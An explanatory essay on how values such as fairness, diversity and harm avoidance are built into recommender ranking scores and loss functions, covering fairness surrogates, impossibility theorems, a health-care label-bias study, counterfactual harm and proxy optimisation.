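# Encoding human values and moral judgements into recommender systems and learned objectives

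## What a recommender optimises, and where a value could enter

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a much larger stock and puts them in order. Recommenders fill the feeds of social networks, choose the next video on YouTube and the next song on Spotify, and select stories for news apps and goods for online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender mostly works without a query, which makes it useful for news, since people cannot search for an event they have not heard of.

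A recommender system computes a score for each item and puts the items with the highest scores at the top. People may want a feed to be truthful, fair to unknown musicians, or worth their time, but these wishes affect the order only if somebody turns them into a number or a rule that software can compute. A system's *objective* is the number that its engineers build or train it to maximise. The subject here is how much of what people value can be included in an objective, and what the drawbacks are.

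### Where the question came from

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) treats recommenders as a case of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's behaviour fit the values of the people it acts for. For a recommender, the paper counts users, designers and society as a whole among those people. It then reviews companies' attempts at alignment. Early recommenders ranked items by how likely the user was to click, which rewarded catchy titles over good articles. Engineers at Yahoo and Facebook introduced dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before coming back. Later, Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, and the paper reports that such models worked better than hand-made metrics.

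In case after case, designers identified a problem, built a procedure to detect it, and adjusted the recommender. Stray and colleagues objected that this practice is reactive. Designers first notice the problems that affect them and people they know, and fixing one problem can create another. For example, optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks can reduce clickbait but encourage addiction. The cases are based largely on what companies chose to publish, so they are better evidence of what companies tried than of how well it worked.

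*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a longer work by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, followed and was published in a journal in 2024. Its 22 authors included staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They defined values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition from value-sensitive design, and compiled a list of about thirty from earlier lists and a workshop of some 40 people. The list includes control, mental health, connection, entertainment, privacy, freedom of expression, fairness, accuracy, diversity, constructive discourse, safety and environmental sustainability. Almost all the workshop's participants lived in the United States, so the authors added ideas from elsewhere to try to offset the bias, such as African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds among people. The authors do not claim that the list is complete or universal.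 Some of its values also conflict with each other. Free expression can conflict with safety, and privacy with usefulness, since a platform that guesses a user's illness might help that user but would also intrude on their privacy.

### From a stock of posts to a feed

Most large recommenders share a basic design, which the synthesis by Stray and colleagues describes in simplified form. One example is X (formerly Twitter), which released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X (2026) updated the accompanying documentation in May.

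A recommender first gathers candidates. A platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so a fast, rough procedure narrows them to a few hundred or a few thousand. X draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from other accounts, which it finds by similarity. One neural network turns the user's past behaviour into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted keywords.

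For each remaining post, a transformer (the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots) then estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. These include liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, clicking on it, lingering over it and following its author. They also include marking the post as not interesting, muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post.

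The system then combines the predictions into a *ranking score*, a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + wₙ × P(actionₙ)

Here P(action₁) is the predicted probability of the first action, and w₁ is the weight that sets how much that action counts. On X, likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X's documentation gives the formula without the weights, but a larger code release in August 2026 included the parameters that weigh the signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

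An invented example shows how the weights can change a ranking. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B draws annoyed replies. It has a 4% chance of a like, an 8% chance of a reply and a 0.4% chance of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.24 and ranks first. If the weight of a reply is lowered from 5 to 2, post A scores 0.09 and post B scores 0, so post A ranks first even though the predictions are the same.

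In the last stage, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then sorts the remaining posts, takes the top of the list, and removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Many platforms also *re-rank* at this stage, which means they compare the ranked items with each other and reorder, add or remove some. The reason is partly technical. X's transformer scores each post without reference to the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system store and reuse them. But variety is a property of a whole set of posts, so a score for one post cannot capture it and a later step has to supply it.

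### What training does

The probabilities come from a model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters using a *loss function*, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a post that the user liked, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the like. The loss is about 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and about 0.5 if it was 60%.

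Gradient descent is the usual method for making the loss small. For every parameter, calculus yields a slope, which tells how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter were slightly larger. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of recorded examples, and repeats:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope

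This puts three conditions on a training target. It must be a number, so that any two settings of the parameters can be ranked. The program must be able to compute it from existing data for a very large number of examples. And it should be *differentiable*, meaning that it changes smoothly with the parameters, because otherwise there is no useful slope to follow. A goal such as "at least three of the top ten songs come from little-known artists" is either met or not met, and a tiny change in a parameter usually makes no difference to it. Engineers then need a *surrogate*, a smooth formula that replaces the quantity they cannot optimise directly.

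Discussions of "the algorithm" often conflate the loss with the ranking score. The loss in the example rewards accurate predictions of likes. A model can accurately predict that a person will reply to an insulting post, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the reply does anyone any good. The ranking score determines whether the post goes to the top of the feed, and more accurate predictions only make the feed follow the score's weights more closely.

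In the preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) doubted that a platform could avoid the difficulty by ruling out what is bad and leaving the good undefined. A news recommender should not promote falsehoods, but that rule does not help it choose among thousands of true stories. It needs some objective to make that choice, so critics who want platforms to stop optimising for engagement still have to say what should replace it.

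### Behaviour, answers and labels

*Engagement* means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Stray and colleagues add in the synthesis that platforms select these behaviours because they are thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party. Whose value comes first also depends on the business model. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute links the tuning of feeds for session length, engagement and return visits to the sale of attention to advertisers. A subscription service instead needs to keep its subscribers.

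Engagement is a *proxy*, something measurable that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. Its great advantage is that behavioural records outnumber survey answers by many orders of magnitude and can be collected without asking anyone. Their meaning is less certain. If older people read more slowly, dwell time will overstate how satisfied they are. Dwell time can also vary with an item's place in the order of clicks, regardless of the item's worth.

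Economists distinguish *revealed preference*, what a person's behaviour suggests they want, from *stated preference*, what they say they want when asked. The two can differ. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that many people report watching more television than they endorse on looking back, and proposed showing users a summary of their past month on a platform and asking how well it matched their goals. Neither kind of preference is simply the true one, because habit, ignorance of the alternatives and lowered expectations all shape behaviour, and people's answers depend on the wording of the question and their wish to look good.

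Some platforms survey their users. Facebook has asked whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with earlier recommendations, though such surveys reach only a small fraction of users. Recommenders also use labels from people who judge items against a written description. Most of these people are paid raters, but at the Swedish public broadcaster, editors rate each story for importance, public service value and how long it will stay current.

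When few users respond, a platform can train a model on their answers to predict, from behaviour, what everyone else would have answered. Stray and colleagues describe this as common in the industry but little discussed. They consider it promising but warn that a predicted answer is another proxy, which the platform has to keep checking against real answers. Developers can extend the idea with a *reward model*, which they train on human judgements. They then use its score as the objective for training a second model, which learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

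### Six places where a value can enter

Stray and colleagues (2021) distinguish adjustments made at training, at launch and at serving, when the system assembles a feed. A finer division gives six places where a value could enter.

A value can enter as a constraint, a limit that holds whatever the scores are. For example, a platform can remove gore, or it can require that a fifth of a feed come from small creators and maximise the feed's total score within that limit. Constraints suit values that can be expressed as a limit, provided that people can agree where to set it. This is hard for hate speech, because people constantly dispute its definition.

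It can enter as a term in the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much accuracy the system gives up for a given reduction in the penalty. Stray and colleagues cite work by Singh and others on items that are harmless one at a time but unhealthy in large numbers, such as diet videos for someone with an eating disorder. Singh and others penalised the average share of such items shown to the users who received the most of them, which improved outcomes for both the worst-off users and the average user.

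A third place where a value could enter is the weights of the ranking score, which are the easiest to change but harder to set well. For Twitter, Milli and others treated the rarely used "see less often" button as a reliable sign of negative value. They then used its statistical relation to likes, shares and other actions to estimate how much each of those actions should count. This method concentrates the human judgement in the decision to trust that button.

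Fourth, a value can become a label that a model learns to predict. Raters mark posts as clickbait or not, or as inspiring or not, a model learns to imitate them, and its output joins the ranking score beside the predicted actions:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ) + Σ vⱼ × signalⱼ

Each signal is one of these outputs or another measurement, such as a source's credibility, and v is its weight. Such a model also inherits the raters' disagreements and biases. The 2021 paper mentions race- and gender-biased errors in classifiers of "toxic" language.

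Fifth, a platform can re-rank its recommendations. Spotify has worked with a definition that counts a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Re-ranking is the natural place to apply this definition, because it depends on the whole list.

The sixth place a value can enter is the choice of metrics used to decide which changes to release. Before releasing a change, a product team usually runs an A/B test, in which randomly selected users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, and compares the two on a few metrics. If accuracy or well-being is among the metrics, and the team prefers changes that raise it, that value shapes the product over the years even though no ranking score includes it. But if the team judges every change by time spent, a series of small releases can undo whatever a colleague wrote into the weights.

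### One value, followed through

Stray and colleagues work through an imagined case in which a news service wants its readers to understand political views other than their own. They drew on their experience at several companies because few public documents describe how platforms do such work. Their account is therefore a practitioners' description of how this work can go, and outsiders have little to check it against. The case still shows which questions evidence about any value has to answer.

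One question is whether people can write the value down. "Diversity" alone would not be enough, so the service in the example settles on *productive* diversity, meaning disagreement that turns out constructive, and asks raters, "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" This choice assumes that readers now see too little variety and that more of it will make them more tolerant. According to the paper, the evidence for both assumptions is mixed.

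Engineers can measure diversity by training a model on raters' answers to predict whether a given list of articles is diverse enough. Scoring whole lists takes more computation than scoring single articles, so the engineers may also need a new ranking method. If an A/B test then shows more diversity and less engagement, people inside the company negotiate over whether to give up some engagement or some diversity. Once the change is live, they may set a guardrail, a limit on how far later changes may reduce diversity.

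A measure tends to stop tracking its target once it is optimised, a problem known as *Goodhart's law*. When pupils' promotion depends on test scores, for example, teachers begin to teach to the test, and the scores come to mean something else. Similarly, a feed tuned to satisfy the diversity model may fill with lists that the model accepts but readers would reject. Under the synthesis, the service therefore keeps surveying readers or raters, retrains the model on their answers, and tests separately whether readers have become more tolerant. That test is slow, since users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender. Most recommenders in use instead rank items by the user's immediate response.

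## Turning fairness and harm into terms of a loss function

The news service used raters' answers instead of a definition of diversity. For fairness and harm, researchers have written definitions exact enough to compute, which makes it easier to find the step at which each value becomes hard to use. Most fairness research is about classifiers, models that sort people or items into two classes, such as applicants who get a loan and applicants who don't. A recommender similarly sorts items into those it shows and those it leaves out.

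### A gap without a slope

Under *demographic parity*, a common definition of fairness, a model has to select the same share of every group. Suppose a music service recommends each song that scores above 0.5, and wants to recommend equal shares of the songs by little-known artists (group A) and by famous artists (group B). It can easily compute how far it is from that goal:

gap = share of group A above 0.5 − share of group B above 0.5

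This gap, like the target of three little-known artists in the top ten, gives gradient descent no useful slope. Raising a song's score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the gap, while raising it from 0.499 to 0.501 abruptly changes the song's count towards the group's share from 0 to 1.

The simplest surrogate lets each song count as its score instead of as 0 or 1. The penalty then depends on the difference between the groups' mean scores, which changes smoothly. Zafar and others published a version of this penalty in 2017, and Donini and others followed in 2018. An invented example shows how it can fail:

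| Group | Scores of its four songs | Mean score | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.10 | 0.4075 | 75% |
| B | 0.90, 0.45, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.4075 | 25% |

The means are equal, so the penalty is zero, but the service recommends three of the four songs in group A and only one in group B. The score of 0.90 raises group B's mean a great deal but adds only one song to the selection. If the three scores of 0.51 fell to 0.49, the penalty would rise only from zero to 0.015, even though the service would no longer recommend anything from group A.

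The threshold does not appear in this penalty, as *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) noted in deriving an equivalent constraint. In the example, the penalty is therefore zero whether the threshold is 0.15 or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.15, the service would recommend 75% of each group, but with a threshold of 0.6, it would recommend none of group A and 25% of group B.

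In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) proved that adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves the linear surrogate unchanged, however much it changes the true gap. They also found that the surrogate works worst with flexible models, which can lower the penalty by changing a few people's scores a great deal while leaving almost everyone on the same side of the decision threshold. On Adult, a standard dataset drawn from the US census, tightening the fairness setting had no effect on the true gap unless they also kept the model simple.

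Curved surrogates follow the jump more closely, but they also have problems. Wu and others (2019) bounded the true gap from above and below to guarantee that it would stay within chosen limits. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and others found that no model could satisfy both bounds when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in either direction. Two shares can never differ by more than 1, so on that dataset the guarantee was available only for limits that every model already meets.

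*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the distance between the surrogate and the true measure the "surrogate-fairness gap". The gap tends to be larger for surrogates that grow without limit as a score moves away from the threshold, and it stays bounded for sigmoids, S-shaped curves that level off at both ends. In the songs example, suppose each song counts as 1/(1 + e^(−k(score − 0.5))), where k sets how steep the curve is. The surrogate difference between the groups is 9 percentage points with k = 20 and 41 with k = 200, against a true difference of 50. But with k = 200 the slope is again close to zero for most songs, because the steeper curve is almost flat away from the threshold.

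*Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) compared several of these surrogates with the true objective. The older surrogates were convex (bowl-shaped), so training can reliably find their lowest point. In one illustration, that point was close to a useless model that gives everyone the same score, while a tighter convex formula gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The paper also found that models meeting the true constraint tend to place many people very close to the threshold, like the songs at 0.51, so a slight disturbance can undo the equality on new data.

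A surrogate can also work well. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) studied a different goal, lowering the highest error rate of any group. On one dataset, used to predict which customers of a Portuguese bank would take out a term deposit, the trade-off curve had a similar shape whether the researchers measured the smooth loss or the actual errors. An engineer can check each case, since measuring the actual errors takes little computation once a model exists.

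Engineers can also work with the true rates instead of a surrogate, most directly by setting the thresholds after training. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.15 for group B selects 75% of each. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) penalized the difference in actual acceptance rates and showed that threshold policies solve the resulting problem. Using separate thresholds requires access to each person's group at decision time, which may be unwelcome or impossible.

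Lohaus and colleagues used group membership only in training, not as an input to the model. Their method, SearchFair, adds a surrogate to the loss as a penalty with weight λ. The surrogate keeps its sign, so raising λ far enough usually shifts the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. Under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero at some value in between. SearchFair looks for that value by repeatedly training a model, measuring its true gap and adjusting λ, halving the search range each time. Cotter and others (2019) set up training as a game between two players. One adjusts the model using a surrogate, and the other adjusts the size of the penalty using the true constraint.

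In tests on six datasets, each repeated ten times, SearchFair brought the true gap close to zero every time, and only the method of Cotter and others matched it. Accuracy often fell only slightly. On Adult, however, every method that reached demographic parity produced a model that gave almost everybody the same answer. A better surrogate would not restore the lost accuracy, because demographic parity itself was hard to reconcile with accurate prediction on those data. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, then, the missing slope is a technical problem with workable solutions.

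### Which rates should be equal

Someone has to choose a definition of fairness before choosing a surrogate for it, and the right definition depends on the use. Lohaus and colleagues contrast a college that wants a diverse intake with a bank that lends money. Demographic parity may suit the college. If one group repays loans less often, the bank may reasonably lend to fewer of its members, but it should follow equality of opportunity, which gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

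The choice between definitions of fairness became famous through a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

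Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the definitions conflict whenever the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who really have the predicted outcome, such as reoffending. Precision is the share of flagged people who have it, and the miss rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom it flags anyway. These four quantities always satisfy an identity:

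false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome, and the model flags 400 of them. Since 80% of the people it flags have the outcome, it flags 500 in all. It therefore wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the outcome, a false-positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 200 people have the outcome, and the model flags 160 of them and 200 people in all. It wrongly flags 40 of the 800 people without the outcome, or 5%. The model is four times as likely to flag a person without the outcome in the first group as in the second, even though its precision and miss rate are the same in both.

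Engineers could raise the second group's false-positive rate to 20% by flagging 160 of the 800 people without the outcome instead of 40. But the model would then flag 320 people in that group, only half of whom have the outcome, so precision would fall from 80% to 50%. No amount of training or data removes this conflict as long as the base rates differ and the model makes errors of this kind. The same conflict arises in a classifier for abusive posts if some groups' posts break the rules more often than others'.

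*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. The first of its three fairness conditions is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

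Some algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not, with x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. With base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which describes a model that is certain about everyone and always right. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

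One reply is that the moral choice these theorems describe already existed. The identity holds for any procedure that sorts people into two classes, including a judge who decides without a computer. A judge can leave the choice unstated, but an engineer who writes a penalty has to name the rates it compares. The reply is right about the arithmetic, and it changes what the theorems imply about encoding fairness. Each definition of fairness can be written as a one-line formula. The difficulty is that several definitions are defensible, and mathematics alone cannot determine which to use.

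The choice depends on who bears which error. A defendant who would not have reoffended has the most to lose from a false positive, while a judge who relies on the scores needs them to mean the same thing for everyone. A compromise is also possible. In the example, a precision of 65% in the second group would give it a false-positive rate of about 11%, with the miss rate unchanged. Choosing between that and a precision of 80% with a false-positive rate of 5% requires a judgement about what people owe each other.

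Some definitions of fairness are also harder to train for. Precision, for example, is a fraction whose denominator, the number of people flagged, changes with the model. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) notes that constraints on group performance are in general not convex, and handles them by solving simpler problems with linear constraints.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

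A model can meet a sensible definition of fairness and still treat people unfairly if it predicts the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could examine the software's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as the patients' later health, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital.

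The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help.

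Race was not among the software's inputs. The cause was the label, the quantity its developers trained it to predict. They wanted to find patients with great health needs, but the label they chose was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. This choice was common in the industry and looked reasonable, since sicker people cost more on average. The cost predictions were also well calibrated by race. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

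But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers described in the literature, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and doctors' differing treatment of Black patients. Because less money went to Black patients at the same level of illness, an accurate cost forecast was bound to understate their needs. A penalty for miscalibrated cost predictions would have changed very little, because those predictions were already close to calibrated.

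The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They measured how many of the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk were Black, and these patients' share of all costs and chronic conditions.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
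| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models performed reasonably well on one another's measures, so comparing accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem. Yet the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group almost doubled between the first label and the last. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which shows the size of the disparity rather than the effect of any of the new labels.

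Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but their judgement had little effect on the share of Black patients in the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If patients had been chosen at random within each level of risk score, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the data and the training method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

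This is strong evidence that the choice of label can matter more than the choice of fairness penalty, and that changing a label can be a practical remedy. But the change required the right records. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition is recorded only after a diagnosis, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances of getting one. Blood tests gave the researchers a partial check on that. A recommender that predicts engagement is open to the same error as software that predicts cost, and a platform seldom has a measure like blood tests to check its predictions against.

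### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Better labels still describe only what happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argued in *Counterfactual harm* that harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. They started from a leading philosophical account, which holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Their main example involves two drugs for a disease that half of patients survive without treatment.

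An objective that counts survivors can give the same value to a drug that harms no one and a drug that kills people who would have lived. In one example, 50 of every 100 patients would live without treatment. Drug 1 cures 60% of the other 50 and does nothing else, so 80 patients survive. Drug 2 saves 80% of all patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80 survive again. Everyone who dies on drug 1 would have died without it. If the allergy is equally common among patients who would and would not have survived untreated, 10 of the 20 patients killed by drug 2 would have lived.

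Richens and colleagues turned this comparison into a number. Utility, U, measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the *default action* is the action with which the actual one is compared:

harm = average of max(0, U under the default action − U as it turned out)

The formula averages over what could have happened to this person under the default action, given what did happen. The max leaves out cases where she would have been no better off. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. In the example, living has utility 1, dying has utility 0, and the default is no treatment. Drug 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. Drug 2 saves 40 of the 50 patients who would have died, so it has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both drugs, so an objective based on survival alone scores them equally.

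An objective that can distinguish them subtracts the harm a second time:

adjusted utility = U − λ × harm

The parameter λ sets how much more a harm should weigh than an equal benefit. Drug 1 scores 0.8 and drug 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so drug 1 scores higher for any λ above zero.

Richens and colleagues proved that no repair that leaves out counterfactuals, such as giving deaths after drug 2 a lower score than deaths after drug 1, is safe everywhere. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Most objectives in machine learning are factual, including the score of a reward model. An action is needlessly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will cause maximising the objective to select a needlessly harmful action.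 The result holds even if engineers retrain the model after the change, provided that outcomes matter enough to the person and that at least two actions besides the default are available.

Suppose the two drugs swapped effects, so that drug 1 caused the allergic reaction and drug 2 was harmless. Each drug would still save 80% of patients, so all the outcome statistics would stay the same. An objective with an extra penalty for deaths after drug 2 would still favour drug 1, even though drug 1 would now be the harmful one. Maximising the adjusted utility never leads to a needlessly harmful action, because harm is calculated from a causal model, which would reflect the swap.

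The theorem establishes that a damaging change exists for every factual objective, but it does not estimate how often such changes occur or how much harm they do. It also assumes that the adjusted objective uses a correct causal model.

Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant managing Alice's investment. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which also multiplies any loss by 20. One that penalises variation in the return never makes the certain trade, however strong the penalty, because changing or cancelling the stake always scores better. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough makes the certain trade, since that can only leave Alice better off.

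A more realistic test used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that other researchers had estimated from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but with a λ of 100 the best dose was 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. The model assumes a pattern of variation among patients, and nobody tested these doses on patients.

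The definition's main weakness in practice is that it requires knowing how the same patient would fare both with and without a drug, which nobody can observe. A trial of either drug in the example would find that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% with treatment. Given those figures, for every 100 patients treated, the drug could have killed anywhere from 0 to 20 who would otherwise have lived. The figure of 10 for drug 2 depends on the assumption about the allergy, and the figure of 0 for drug 1 depends on knowing how that drug works.

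Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, distinguish counterfactual definitions of this kind from interventionist ones, which use only what investigators can observe under the treatment given. After the computer scientists Mueller and Pearl objected to doing without counterfactuals, Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder* (2024) showed that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm, so people on either side of the dispute would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

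If doctors can test for the allergy, they can see from ordinary statistics that half of allergic patients survive untreated and none survive drug 2, so they can withhold the drug without any counterfactual reasoning. Without a test, they can still prefer drug 1, but only by relying on a causal assumption that survival figures alone cannot confirm. Similarly, a platform can learn from an A/B test that a change in ranking lowered average well-being, but not which users would have been fine without the change.

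Choosing the default action is another difficulty. Compared with a world in which Alice gives Bob her golf clubs, keeping them harms him, but most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default here is for Alice to keep the clubs. If she were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid for them, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would count as harm. They treat the default as part of any question about harm, much as a medical trial has to specify what it compares a drug with, and they offer no general method for choosing it.

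That is a reasonable answer, but it requires a judgement about what people owe each other before the formula can produce a number. The harm done by a feed could be measured against a chronological feed, last year's ranking or no app at all. If a company takes its current ranking as the default, keeping that ranking will count as harmless, because an action never harms anyone compared with itself. The formula also takes each person's utility as given, even though people disagree about what is harmful.

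The analyst must make a further choice when an action affects the outcome partly through other people's behaviour. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his clubs a moment before Eve would have. The simple formula finds no harm, because Bob would have lost them anyway. Richens and colleagues do find harm, by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and counting only the direct effect of the robbery. But in another of their cases, which has the same causal structure, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. There they count the total effect, including what Eve would have done. The formula can give the intuitive answer in both cases only because the analyst decides which causal paths count.

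Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a rival definition that compares the outcome with a default *utility*, a level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when an alternative would have led to something better. They accept that people will disagree about the level and see this as an advantage, because it shows what the disagreement is about. For example, a family and a hospital that dispute whether a missed tumour harmed a patient may disagree about what care the patient was entitled to expect.

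The two definitions give different results for drug 1. Richens and colleagues compare it with no treatment and find no harm. They point out that the quantitative version of the rival definition compares it with the best available alternative, so it counts as harmed the patients who die on drug 1 but would have lived on drug 2. If resistance to drug 1 and allergy to drug 2 are independent, that is 16 of every 100 patients. Richens and colleagues call this a failure to benefit, and add that searching through all the alternatives is too slow for models with many variables.

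Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who concluded from earlier disputes of this kind that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved concepts should replace it. They reply that laws and regulations already rely on the word, and that automated systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to fall back on.

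## What proofs show about optimising a stand-in for what people want

After choosing a definition of fairness or harm, an engineer usually has to optimise a proxy for it. The developers of the health software, for example, predicted costs in place of illness. Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a proxy may stop tracking its target once it is optimised, but engineers can't use it to work out how much damage to expect or when a proxy is good enough. Some researchers have studied these questions with mathematical models, where they can state every assumption and prove what follows.

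Goodhart's law also covers several different failures, four of which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In the regressional form, picking the items with the highest scores also picks those whose scores are too high by luck. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for extreme ones. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal tend to occur together, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial form, people learn what a measure rewards and exploit it, as writers of clickbait do.

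### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective, the proxy, includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute. Resources are limited, so once they run out, the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. No attribute can fall below a minimum level. The machine changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

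Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

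To put numbers on this, suppose that every floor is 0, that revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each, and that the machine keeps them equal to each other as it raises them, taking equally from diversity and well-being:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
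| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. Then the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls below where it started.

Suppose the machine stopped optimising while well-being was still above its minimum. It could still raise the proxy by lowering well-being slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue, so it had not finished optimising. The same argument applies to any attribute the proxy omits and any method of optimisation.

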